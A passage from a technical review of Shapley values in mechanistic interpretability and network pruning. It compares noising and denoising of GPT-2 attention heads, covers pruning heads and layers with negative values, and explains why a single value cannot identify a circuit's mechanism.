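| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | 0.29 (12) | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 | 1.43 |
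| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | −0.47 (142) | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 | 0.31 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 (1) | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 1.08 (2) | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 | 0.55 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 (144) | −1.61 (144) | 0.37 | −1.43 |

Noising and denoising miss different parts of the circuit. Noising underrates the name movers and several of their backups, because other heads make up for the loss. Denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name, because they can do little on a prompt that has no repeated name. Eight of these nine heads rank outside the top 26 by denoising, but all nine rank inside it by noising.

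The averages in the last column come from a separate game for each head, so they don't add up to a common total. A game among all 144 heads could give quite different values, because the parts of the bypass would then join the coalition one at a time.

### How far the two rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ranked all the heads by each test on several tasks and computed the rank correlation between the two rankings.

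| Task | Difference between clean and corrupted prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The starting year changes | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
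| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The starting year changes | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

The size of the interaction explains most of this pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how strongly the later layers curve between the two states. The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass doesn't move, or if the later layers just add their effects. Similar prompts move both only a little, so the two tests nearly agree.

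Choosing similar prompts to avoid interactions improves the agreement between rankings by narrowing what the comparison measures. When the names swap places, both prompts contain a repeated name, so the heads that detect the repetition account for less of the difference between the prompts. Noising then ranks none of the four induction heads, which belong to this group, in the top 26, although the one in layer 5 ranks second with unrelated names.

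Some test models also have far weaker interactions than trained ones. Tracr compiles hand-written programs into transformers, which researchers use to test circuit-finding methods because they already know the correct circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component and pair of inputs in 99 of 129 such programs. Success on these models is therefore weak evidence that a one-at-a-time ranking will work on a trained language model.

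They did not compute Shapley values, so their correlations don't show how close either test comes to the Shapley ranking. When the two tests, which are the two ends of the Shapley average, rank the heads almost independently, as in GPT-2 medium, they can't both be close to the Shapley ranking. A high correlation is less informative, because most of the average comes from cases between the two ends.

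### Sets of components

Researchers usually noise components one at a time and then ablate the top-ranked ones together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a set is the sum of the individual noising effects plus a cross-interaction x(T) for every subset T of two or more components. These cross-interactions are the Harsanyi dividends of a game whose score is the loss from ablating a set. That game has the same Shapley values as the original one, which gives

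φ(i) = noising effect of i + Σ over all T containing i, with |T| ≥ 2, of x(T)/|T|.

The Shapley value is thus the leave-one-out effect corrected for interactions that appear when other components are also ablated. In the three-head game, A's noising effect is 0, but ablating A and B together loses 3, so their cross-interaction is 3. The cross-interaction among all three heads is −3. Each interaction is split equally among the heads involved, so A's Shapley value is 0 + 3/2 − 3/3 = 0.5.

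A positive cross-interaction between two components means that each matters more once the other is gone, while a negative one means that each matters less, often because one depends on the other. Cross-interactions were negative for all 36 pairs made up of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects the repeated name.

Two MLPs in GPT-2 small overlap on the greater-than task. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so their cross-interaction is 0.216. In a game between these two MLPs, with the rest of the network intact, their Shapley values are 0.48 and 0.63. Their leave-one-out effects rank them in the same order but add up to only 80% of the joint loss.

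Ablating a group of heads can do less damage than ablating only some of them. On the IOI task, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered it by 4.75. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, so without the circuit these heads push the model towards the wrong name.

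If we treat the circuit and the remaining heads as two players, the circuit's Shapley value is about 3.5 and the other heads' is about 0.2. The second value is small because it averages a substantial benefit and a substantial harm. Components can therefore have large effects even when their Shapley value is near zero, and the same is true of leave-one-out effects.

The total that a game divides also depends on the activations of the components outside it. A game among the 26 circuit heads divides a total of 4.75 if the other heads keep their clean activations, but only 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24 if the researcher holds them at their corrupted activations.

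### Direct comparisons with Shapley rankings

Few studies compute Shapley values and leave-one-out effects for the same components. Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024) did this in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* for two layers of a small digit classifier, with 10 and 20 filters. They searched for the best sets of one to five filters to keep in a layer, and the best sets to remove. They measured how much each ranking's top choices overlapped with these sets. Higher scores are better, and the last row gives the best score any single ranking could reach.

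| Ranking | 10 filters, keep | 10 filters, remove | 20 filters, keep | 20 filters, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.702 | 0.916 | 0.332 | 0.330 |
| Partial Shapley value, up to three filters removed | 0.584 | 0.878 | 0.332 | 0.364 |
| Shapley value, sampled orderings | 0.676 | 0.918 | 0.452 | 0.372 |
| Shapley value, exact | 0.688 | 0.944 | – | – |
| Best possible ranking | 0.874 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.740 |

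In the smaller layer, leave-one-out did about as well as the exact Shapley value. In the larger one, the Shapley ranking was clearly better at choosing filters to keep and slightly better at choosing filters to remove. Adamczewski and colleagues suggest that larger layers have more redundancy, which removing one filter at a time can't reveal. That fits the theory, but two layers of one network can't establish a trend. The partial Shapley value did little or no better than leave-one-out in three of the four tests, so removing a few filters at a time from the intact network is not a reliable substitute for sampling subsets of all sizes.

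The evidence for Shapley values is stronger in two comparisons covered earlier, one in Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network and the other in Ghorbani and Zou's class-specific filter test, although the filter test used few images.

For transformers, the only direct comparison seems to be Yang's game with eight heads in two layers, where Shapley and patching scores correlated at 0.84. So few heads leave little room for the redundancy found in a large language model.

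*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating one head at a time barely changed the logit difference on most inputs. Its own method ablates many heads at once. Rankings from ablating more than half of the heads needed fewer heads to reproduce the model's behaviour than rankings from ablating smaller fractions. These scores are not Shapley values, but they suggest that heavily ablated networks can provide useful information about heads.

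Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, tested whether scoring sets of heads improves on noising single heads. Their method draws sets of heads, noises each set and raises the scores of heads in the sets where noising does the most damage. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them. They compared it with single-head noising on five tasks in each of three language models. The main test ablated the top-ranked heads and measured the damage as a share of the damage from ablating every head, with extra weight on small circuits.

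| Ranking of the heads | Average damage score |
|---|---|
| Sets of heads, best settings for each task | 0.67 |
| Sets of heads, one group of settings per model | 0.65 |
| Single-head noising, signed effects | 0.64 |
| Single-head noising, absolute effects | 0.56 |

Using sets gained 0.01, or 0.03 when the researchers chose the best-scoring settings for each task. Ignoring the signs of the noising effects hurt results more than ignoring interactions did. Signed noising was nearly as good as the more elaborate method for finding just a short list of heads whose removal disrupts a task. It took longer on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, at 97 minutes compared with 14 to 16.

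Despite that average, noising can misrepresent what individual heads do. On the IOI task, the same study found a noising effect of 0.74 for the backup name movers and only 0.14 for the primary ones. When it also prevented later components from compensating, the effect was 1.16 for the primary name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

### Where to spend the Shapley samples

One-at-a-time patching tests take little compute and are most useful for deciding which components need sampling. The following procedure assumes a game whose players are the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

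1. Fix the players, the output measure and the baseline, and record v(N) and v(∅).
2. Ablate each head in the otherwise intact network to get its leave-one-out effect.
3. Restore each head alone while holding all the others at their baselines, to get its solo effect. Use the same prompts as in step 2.
4. Compute the difference between the two effects for each head, with its standard error across prompts.
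5. Sort the heads by the pattern in the table below.
6. Sample marginal contributions for the heads whose effects disagree, and for any that the checks in the table add to the list.

Steps 1 to 3 take 290 evaluations, about as many as two random orderings of all the heads.

| Result of the two tests | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect is larger | The head needs other heads | Sample it |
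| Solo effect is larger | Other heads can do part of its job | Sample it |
| Both similar and clearly nonzero | Interactions are weak or cancel | Use the average, after a spot check |
| Both near zero | The head is irrelevant or has a substitute | Ablate all such heads together |

The last row matters because components that substitute for each other can have leave-one-out and solo effects of zero. A and B do, so the procedure would discard both if it looked only for disagreement between the two measures. Ablating them together lowers the logit difference by 3, although their separate effects predict no change. If ablating a group of apparently irrelevant heads together also lowers the logit difference, the researcher can split the group in half and ablate each half with the other intact. If neither half has an effect alone, the substitutes are in different halves, and another split may put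 them in the same one.

The noising and denoising effects can also mislead when they agree on a value away from zero. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, head 2 of layer 11 had a noising effect of −0.359 and a denoising effect of −0.361, which suggests that it harms the task regardless of what other heads do. After the researchers ablated the three name movers, its noising effect became +0.24. A few full orderings are a reasonable spot check for such cases. Five orderings take 715 evaluations and give every head five marginal contributions at random coalition sizes. A head whose contributions vary widely should be added to the list for sampling, even if its noising and denoising effects agree.

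Suppose 20 heads remain on the list. The researcher should keep all 144 heads as players but measure only those 20 in each random ordering. Each measurement takes at most two evaluations, so 400 orderings take at most 16,000, compared with about 57,000 for measuring every head. This estimates the same Shapley values as the full calculation, which a smaller game among only the 20 heads would not. Heads with strong interactions also tend to have more variable contributions, so the researcher should stop when the standard errors are small enough, not after a fixed number of orderings.

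## Pruning and repair by removing components with negative values

A negative Shapley value means that a component lowers the score, on average, when it joins a random coalition. Removing the component should therefore raise the score without changing any other weights. Researchers have tried this repair on multilingual models and biased face classifiers, and have also made networks smaller by removing the lowest-ranked components. But the value is an average over many coalitions, so removing the component from one particular network may not raise the score.

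### A negative value on a useful component

Two components have the following scores.

| Intact components | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| 1 only | 1 |
| 2 only | −3 |
| Both | 2 |

Component 2 lowers the score by 3 when added to the empty coalition and raises it by 1 when component 1 is already present. Its Shapley value is (−3 + 1)/2 = −1, and component 1's is (1 + 5)/2 = 3. Removing component 2 lowers the score from 2 to 1, even though its Shapley value is negative. A head that copies names could behave like this if it copies the wrong name when the heads that steer it are missing.

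The Harsanyi dividends explain the wrong sign. Component 2 has a dividend of −3 on its own and shares a dividend of 4 with component 1. Its Shapley value includes half of the shared dividend, which gives −3 + 2 = −1. Removing it from the intact network removes both dividends in full, so its leave-one-out effect is −3 + 4 = 1.

Removing a component with a positive value can also raise the score. Suppose the score is 0 with neither component, 3 with component 1 alone, 2 with component 2 alone and 2.5 with both. Component 2 then has a Shapley value of 0.75, but removing it raises the score from 2.5 to 3.

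Removing several components at once adds another risk. For example, X and Y might both correct the same error made by Z and together overcorrect it.

| Intact components | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| X only, or Y only | −1 |
| X and Y | −5 |
| Z only | 2 |
| Z with X, or Z with Y | 4 |
| All three | 3 |

Components X and Y each have a Shapley value of −1, and Z has a value of 5. Removing only X or only Y raises the score from 3 to 4, but removing both lowers it to 2. After X is removed, the Shapley value of Y becomes (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5, so a researcher who re-estimates the values after the first removal keeps Y.

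A safer procedure uses the values only to draw up a list of candidates.

1. List the components whose upper confidence limit is below zero.
2. Ablate each of them alone in the intact network, and drop those whose removal lowers the score.
3. Remove the one whose removal helps most.
4. Repeat step 2 in the reduced network. If the score has changed a lot, estimate the values again.
5. When no further removal helps, test the result on prompts that played no part in the choice.

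For a list of six heads, the single ablations take at most 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 evaluations. Running step 2 on every component also finds harmful components whose values are positive. Step 5 matters because the lowest estimate in a long list is low partly by chance, which may be why removing Mixtral's lowest-ranked expert barely improved its accuracy.

Removing components in steps can still miss the best set. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) deleted layers from a language model and measured its perplexity, where lower is better. Deleting layer 27 did the least damage. With layer 27 gone, the best second choice was layer 10, which gave a perplexity of 15.45. Deleting layers 10 and 11 instead gave 15.43. The difference is tiny, but only a test of all the pairs would find the better one.

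### Harmful heads in a multilingual model

Held and Yang tested this kind of pruning on the multilingual model XLM-R, fine-tuned only on English data. They wanted to know whether some heads help with particular languages and interfere with others. They multiplied the output of each of the 144 heads by a gate of 1 or 0, which makes the baseline zero, and scored coalitions by accuracy on 512 examples in the target language. They then removed every head whose Shapley value had a negative upper confidence bound and measured accuracy on separate test data.

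Held and Yang tested the Shapley method on two tasks. In XNLI, which covers 15 languages, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other task was labelling each word's part of speech, in 13 languages. They compared the method with removing the same number of heads either at random or by a score that Michel, Levy and Neubig proposed in 2019, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gate.

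| Heads removed | Average change on XNLI, in points | Change in Chinese part-of-speech accuracy (50.2% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −3.5 | +5.1 |
| Smallest gradients | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| Negative Shapley values | +1.59 | +12.4 |

On XNLI, the method removed between four and nine heads per language, and the gain was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 languages. Chinese had the largest gain, 3.8 points, but the gradient score did equally well there.

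The part-of-speech results are less even. Seven languages had no heads with clearly negative values, so nothing changed. The other six gained 3.4 points on average, but only 1.6 without Chinese. The method removed 18 heads for Chinese, but removing 18 random heads produced about 40% of the same gain. The English-trained tagger mislabeled half of the Chinese words, so part of the improvement may come from disrupting a tagger that transferred poorly rather than from finding the heads responsible.

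Swahili was the exception on XNLI. Its accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, which is not significant, and its values were much less rank-correlated with those of the other languages. The fifth head in layer 6 had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. In one example, this head linked the endings of two Swahili verb forms that both mean "I live". Held and Yang suggest that it detects an uncommon Swahili pattern and adds noise elsewhere, although Swahili also had the least pretraining data of all the languages.

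Shapley values computed on English worked almost as well on XNLI as values computed on each target language, probably because this head also has a negative value for English. With the English values, eight languages gained the same amount as with their own values, five gained less, and German and Urdu gained more. Swahili lost 0.1 points. On part-of-speech tagging, no head had a negative value for English, so the English values did not identify any heads to remove for Chinese.

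The harm a head does is therefore specific to a task. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) proved a version of this for a simplified attention model that learns two tasks with conflicting features. When training starts from small random weights, the conflicting features concentrate in particular heads. Removing those heads improves one task and damages the other, even though training reached the best possible combined result. They also screened heads in real language models, tested joint ablations, and found small sets whose removal improves a given task without fine-tuning. Katzy and colleagues similarly suspect that removing heads improved their results by resolving a competition between circuits.

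### What the truncated values measure

Held and Yang's truncation changes the quantity they estimate, because it skips coalitions with fewer than half of the heads, which account for about half of the Shapley weight. Their bandit sampling only reduces the number of samples needed.

The two-component game shows how much this can matter. A network with one of its two components left still has half of them, so the rule measures each component's contribution when the other is present and skips its contribution to the empty coalition. If the average leaves out the skipped entries, component 1 gets 5 and component 2 gets 1. These are the leave-one-out effects, and component 2's value now has the right sign for deciding whether to remove it. The two values add up to 6, although the score to be divided is 2.

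In a game with 144 heads, the truncated estimate averages a head's effect over networks that keep at least half of their heads. This is a reasonable basis for removing five heads, but a poor one for stating a head's share of the model's accuracy. A head with a negative truncated estimate can also have a positive Shapley value.

Held and Yang also removed heads one at a time in rank order. Accuracy rose for the first six removals. Compared with a ranking from plain Monte Carlo sampling, theirs kept accuracy 1.6 points higher on average over all network sizes, and 15.1 points higher at 44% of the model's capacity. The truncated quantity may suit pruning better, or the plain estimates may have been noisier. The gradient score was 0.6 points worse than their ranking on average and 12.2 points worse at 44%, but it did better once more than 80% of the heads were gone, when neither network was much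 above chance.

Calculating the Shapley values took 3.27 × 10¹⁶ floating-point operations, about 100 times the 3.33 × 10¹⁴ needed for the gradient score, and ran for several days on one graphics processor. The comparison doesn't include a signed score that takes little compute. The size of a gradient doesn't distinguish a harmful head from a helpful one, and neither does the entropy-based score in *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy*, which is calculated without measuring the model's output. Ablating each head once would have given signed scores with only 145 evaluations. The experiment therefore shows that signs matter, but not that averaging over coalitions does.

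### Heads grouped by grammatical phenomenon

*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2025) uses the same estimator to study which heads handle which parts of English grammar. It applies the estimator to BERT and RoBERTa, which have 144 heads each, using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs covering 67 grammatical constructions. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself".

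They trained a small add-on to each model to choose the grammatical sentence in each pair, and shuffled the pairs so that the sentences differed in more than the critical word. For each of the 67 constructions, they computed the values of the 144 heads from 100 pairs. A standard clustering algorithm then used these values to sort the constructions into ten groups.

Six of the ten groups were similar in the two models. Several matched categories from linguistics, such as the rules for words like "ever" that need a negative context, or the rules for "himself" and "herself". The groups were less clear in BERT, where one group held 25 constructions from nine categories. Repeated runs of the clustering also agreed less for BERT. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the reference run, BERT's groups scored 0.50, compared with 0.28 for random groups. RoBERTa's groups scored 0.77, compared with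 0.29 for random groups.

To test the groups, Fekete and Bjerva removed the ten heads with the highest values for one construction and measured accuracy on all the others. If the groups reflect shared heads, accuracy should fall more on constructions in the same group than on the rest. In BERT, this difference was significant for three of the six groups that had a counterpart in RoBERTa. Only two of 125 random groups showed such a difference. For island effects (limits on which words a question can move to the front) and quantifiers, either ten heads were too few to show a difference or the groups were too mixed.

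This supports the claim that some related constructions depend on the same heads, but it does not show what those heads compute. Fekete and Bjerva also warn that part of a head's measured importance may come from the zero ablation itself.

### Repairing bias and vulnerability to attack

Ghorbani and Zou applied the same approach to a SqueezeNet model that classifies faces as male or female. The model was trained on photographs of celebrities and was much less accurate on Black women. They used accuracy on PPB, a dataset that represents Black women, Black men, white women and white men equally, as the score, and then removed the filters with the most negative values.

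The repair raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9% without retraining. Accuracy on white women also rose substantially, and average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell slightly.

Removing the filters also seems to have reduced accuracy on men. If the four groups are the same size, the gain of 27.2 points for Black women adds 6.8 points to the average, which is the entire increase. White women gained too, so accuracy on men must have fallen by about as much as accuracy on white women rose. Because the classifier has only two answers, this means that it answered "female" more often for both women and men. Moving the model's decision threshold would have a similar effect, so a comparison with that simpler change would show how much the choice of filters contributed.

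The second repair concerned adversarial images, which look normal but contain tiny changes that cause a wrong answer. The attacker changed each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255 to make Inception-v3 choose a randomly picked class. Ghorbani and Zou defined the score as the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images, so harmful filters had high values rather than negative ones. By additivity, each filter's value is its contribution to the attack minus its contribution to clean accuracy. The rank correlation between this ranking of filters and the one for ordinary accuracy was only 0.3.

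Removing the top 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. The network gave the correct answer for a large portion of the altered images, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%. But the attacker had designed those images for the original network, and Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that someone who knows which filters are missing can design new images that work. Against images designed for other networks, the removal lowered the success rate by 37% on average.

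### Filters and neurons in smaller networks

Pruning usually aims to make a network smaller with the least possible damage, so the question is whether pruning by Shapley value does less damage than pruning by criteria that take less compute, at the same network size. *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2020) begins with a small network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 10. One hidden unit, C, computes half of their sum. Units A and B each compute half of the difference, one when the first input is larger and the other when the second is. A fourth unit, D, does not affect the output.

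With squared error as the loss, ablating everything raises the loss from 0 to 50. The Shapley values of that increase are 6.25 each for A and B, 37.5 for C and 0 for D. Scores based on the size of a unit's weights, or on how often it is active, take less computation but don't reflect that D has no effect on the output. Gradient scores also take less computation, but they are zero for every unit because the network makes no errors and the loss therefore has zero gradient. However, the leave-one-out effects are about 2.1, 2.1, 29.2 and 0, which rank the units in the same order as the Shapley values. The example supports using ablation but doesn't show a benefit from averaging over coalitions.

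Ancona and colleagues then tested whether negative values identify harmful units. In untrained networks with two hidden layers of 2,048 units, they computed the values on 10,000 training images and removed every unit with a negative value. Accuracy on handwritten digits rose from about 10% to 50% in the best of five networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network reached 23%. Removing many units with negative values at once can therefore raise accuracy, at least in a network where nearly every unit is initially useless.

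In trained networks, they found that the average over images can mislead. Consider two units with these values.

| Unit | Value on individual images | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.02 on every image | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Q | +0.6 on 10% of images, −0.1 on the rest | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Ranking units by their mean Shapley value can remove a unit early even though the network may need it for one class in ten. Ancona and colleagues rank by the mean plus two standard deviations, which protects units whose values vary widely between images but still removes early those that do harm on nearly every image. The adjusted score is no longer a Shapley value of the average loss, but it suits anyone who would rather give up a little average performance than lose a whole class.

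One study compared filter rankings on VGG16, an image classifier, by removing filters one at a time and averaging the increase in test loss. On CIFAR-10, the average increase was 0.31 for the adjusted Shapley ranking, 0.47 for weight size and both gradient criteria, 0.48 for random order and 0.56 for the activity criterion. The study also pruned one layer after another without retraining, using 100 images to compute the scores. Pruning by the Shapley ranking left the network most accurate in all four settings, which included two datasets and pruning rates from 20% to 50%, while the second-best method varied.

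The advantage of Shapley values over the other rankings shrank when more data was available for fine-tuning after pruning, in line with earlier work in which even random pruning caught up. Shapley values are therefore most useful when there is little data for retraining. Computing them for VGG16 took between 4 and 22 seconds per layer, which is slower than the other criteria but faster than training.

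Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues measured the benefit of re-estimating Shapley values during pruning. They reduced LeNet5 to the size their method identified as critical, about 22.5% of its neurons. Choosing all the neurons in one step gave an accuracy of 0.585. Removing a few at a time and re-estimating the values gave 0.871, with less than half the variation between runs. Starting from an empty network and adding the most valuable neurons in steps gave 0.916.

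On AlexNet, a larger image classifier, the result reversed. Estimating one game across the whole network was infeasible, so Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues treated each layer as a separate game and used weight size to decide how many neurons each layer kept. Removing the smallest weights then worked slightly better than the game-theoretic ranking. The game-theoretic ranking was slightly better at some network sizes when they computed the values and tested the network on the same images, but they reject that comparison as unfair. Any small gain from pruning could come from the same overlap in images.

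### Layers of large language models

In work on large language models, the players are usually whole layers. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* uses the layers' Shapley values to decide what share of weights to delete from each layer, rather than removing whole layers. The share deleted from the most valuable layers is up to 20 percentage points lower than the share deleted from the least valuable. A separate method then picks which weights to delete. Wanda uses the size of each weight and of its inputs, while SparseGPT estimates the error that deleting the weight would cause.

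The table gives perplexity for LLaMA-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.68 before pruning.

| Method | 70% deleted, same rate in every layer | 70% deleted, rates from layer values | 50% deleted, same rate | 50% deleted, rates from layer values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 70.84 | 34.95 | 7.09 | 7.06 |
| SparseGPT | 18.42 | 15.10 | 6.87 | 6.83 |

The gain is large only when pruning has badly damaged the model. At 50% sparsity, the layer values lower perplexity by less than 0.05 with either pruning method. To save computation, the Shapley method calculates each layer's value among a few neighbouring layers while keeping all the others intact. This takes 512 evaluations for 32 layers and groups of five. With groups of three or seven, Wanda's perplexity at 50% was 7.09, no better than without the layer values. On the smaller model OPT-2.7B, the layer values made both pruning methods slightly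 worse at 50%.

These games among neighbours measure layers in nearly intact networks, so their results are not the Shapley values of the full game. In practice, they did at least as well as estimates from a general method that samples from all coalitions, which gave a perplexity of 7.11 with Wanda and 6.86 with SparseGPT.

Ding and colleagues remove whole layers. They evaluated 8,000 versions of a 32-layer model, each with 30, 27, 24, 21 or 18 randomly chosen layers kept, and scored each version by the original perplexity divided by the new one. They then trained a small neural network to predict the score from the list of kept layers, and used its predictions for 80,000 more versions to estimate each layer's contribution. The whole process takes about half an hour on one GPU.

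They compared it with two criteria that need less computation on LLaMA-2-7B. ShortGPT removes the layers whose outputs are most similar to their inputs. SLEB compares the model's predictions with and without a layer, and updates its scores after each removal. The numbers are perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Layers removed | ShortGPT | SLEB | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
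| 6 | 36.4 | 19.5 | 18.9 |
| 9 | 82.0 | 27.5 | 24.6 |
| 12 | 158.0 | 58.1 | 38.1 |

Updating the scores after each removal accounts for most of the improvement over ShortGPT, and SLEB does this without any coalitions. The coalition-based ranking is clearly better only when many layers are removed, and even then the result varies between runs. After removing 12 layers, perplexity was 38.1 with the 8,000 sampled versions used for the table, but between 43.9 and 54.6 in other runs with 3,000 to 15,000 versions. Those runs still beat SLEB, but by a much smaller margin. On LLaMA-3-8B with 12 layers removed, SLEB was better on Wikipedia text (127 against 305) and worse on two other collections.

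LLaMA-2-7B averaged 61.9% accuracy on nine question-answering and language tasks before pruning. Removing three layers reduced this to 57.8% with this ranking and 58.2% with the best alternative. Removing 12 layers reduced it to 39.5% and 39.1%, respectively. The choice of ranking mattered far less than the number of layers removed.

Ding and colleagues also varied the sizes of the sampled coalitions, which is relevant to Held and Yang's truncation. When they drew layers at random without controlling how many stayed intact, perplexity after 12 removals was 115.6 instead of 38.1. When most samples had between 10 and 16 layers, it was 74.4. The small network's predictions were also unreliable at those sizes. For a researcher who plans to keep 20 of 32 layers, contributions measured in networks of roughly that size were a better guide than those measured in much smaller networks, although contributions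 measured at the larger size no longer add up to the model's performance.

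## Why a high Shapley value does not identify a mechanism

Pruning needs only a ranking of components, but identifying a mechanism requires explaining how the components produce a behaviour, including what each one reads, what it computes and where its output goes. A Shapley value does not provide most of this information, partly because it reduces a table of scores to one number per component.

### Opposite circuits with equal values

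In a game with n components where v(∅) = 0, the scores of the 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets can take any values. The Shapley formula reduces these scores to n numbers. For ten heads, it reduces 1,023 scores to ten values, so many different games have the same Shapley values.

Two components are enough to show this. Suppose that the intact network scores 1 and the fully ablated one scores 0.

| | Both needed (AND) | Independent | Either suffices (OR) |
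|---|---|---|---|
| Score with one component intact | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score with both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harsanyi dividend of the pair | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Loss from ablating one | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the AND circuit, a component adds 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second, while in the OR circuit it adds 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second. Each component's Shapley value is therefore 1/2 in both circuits. Ablating either component removes the behaviour in the AND circuit, but the OR circuit requires ablating both, so the number of components to ablate can't be determined from the Shapley values.

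The pair's dividend differs between the two circuits, so a natural remedy is to report a score for each pair as well. The best-known such score is the Shapley interaction index, which takes the joint effect of two components minus the sum of their separate effects, and averages this over coalitions of the other components. The index is 1 for the AND circuit and −1 for the OR circuit.

### Three-way parity

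Pair scores can also miss interactions among three components. Aghilar and colleagues prove this with three-bit parity, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. They replace each absent input with a random bit. If any input is random, the output is 1 half of the time, so every incomplete coalition scores 1/2. The full coalition scores 0 or 1, depending on the input. All single and pair dividends are therefore zero, and the trio's dividend is 1/2 or −1/2.

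A method that also scores the trio gives every pair zero. Those zeros are correct, but a reader who sees only the pair scores would conclude that nothing interacts. A method that stops at pairs has to assign the trio's effect to smaller sets. The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's joint effect with the third input present (±1/2) and absent (zero), so it gives each pair ±1/4 even though no pair has any effect without the third.

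Aghilar and colleagues list the Shapley–Taylor and Faith-SHAP indices among those that return zero, but this is true only if the researcher computes them up to trios. If they are computed only up to pairs, their scores must add up to the total, so they too assign the trio's effect to smaller sets. The Shapley–Taylor index, for example, gives each pair ±1/6. Aghilar and colleagues also report that, in trained networks, the parts of their decomposition were up to 411 times as large as the pair scores. With pair scores of ±1/4 the ratio would be 2, so the larger figure probably arises because positive and negative scores cancel across inputs.

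Even the full table of eight scores does not show that the network computes parity. On an input with an odd number of ones, a chain of three heads that together raise the score from 1/2 to 1 would have the same table.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar and colleagues replace the single score with three numbers per component. They measure a component's marginal contribution to every coalition as the reduction in loss, then take the smallest contribution, the largest, and the component's effect on its own.

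- The unique part is the smallest contribution.
- The redundant part is the solo effect minus the smallest contribution.
- The synergistic part is the largest contribution minus the solo effect.

The three parts add up to the largest contribution. Applied to the small games in this report, they give the following results.

| Component | Shapley value | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
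| Either one in the AND circuit | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either one in the OR circuit | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either of two independent components | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Head A in the three-head game | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Head C in the three-head game | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The split distinguishes AND from OR, but it does not detect the redundancy in the three-head game. Head A duplicates B, yet A's redundant part is zero because neither head has any effect without C. A and C also get identical profiles, although their Shapley values differ by a factor of four. Aghilar and colleagues define similar scores for pairs, and these detect the redundancy between A and B.

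The test covered ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using mean ablation and the logit difference. The table shows five of them.

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Solo effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Layer 10, head 0 | Name mover | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 | −0.24 |
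| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.47 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction (helps detect the repeated name) | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 | 0.37 |

Two of the three name movers contribute nothing useful alone but a lot alongside certain other heads, as expected of heads that rely on others to direct them. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that one-at-a-time patching would miss such heads. But their comparison covers only the solo effect, not the leave-one-out effect that most studies use.

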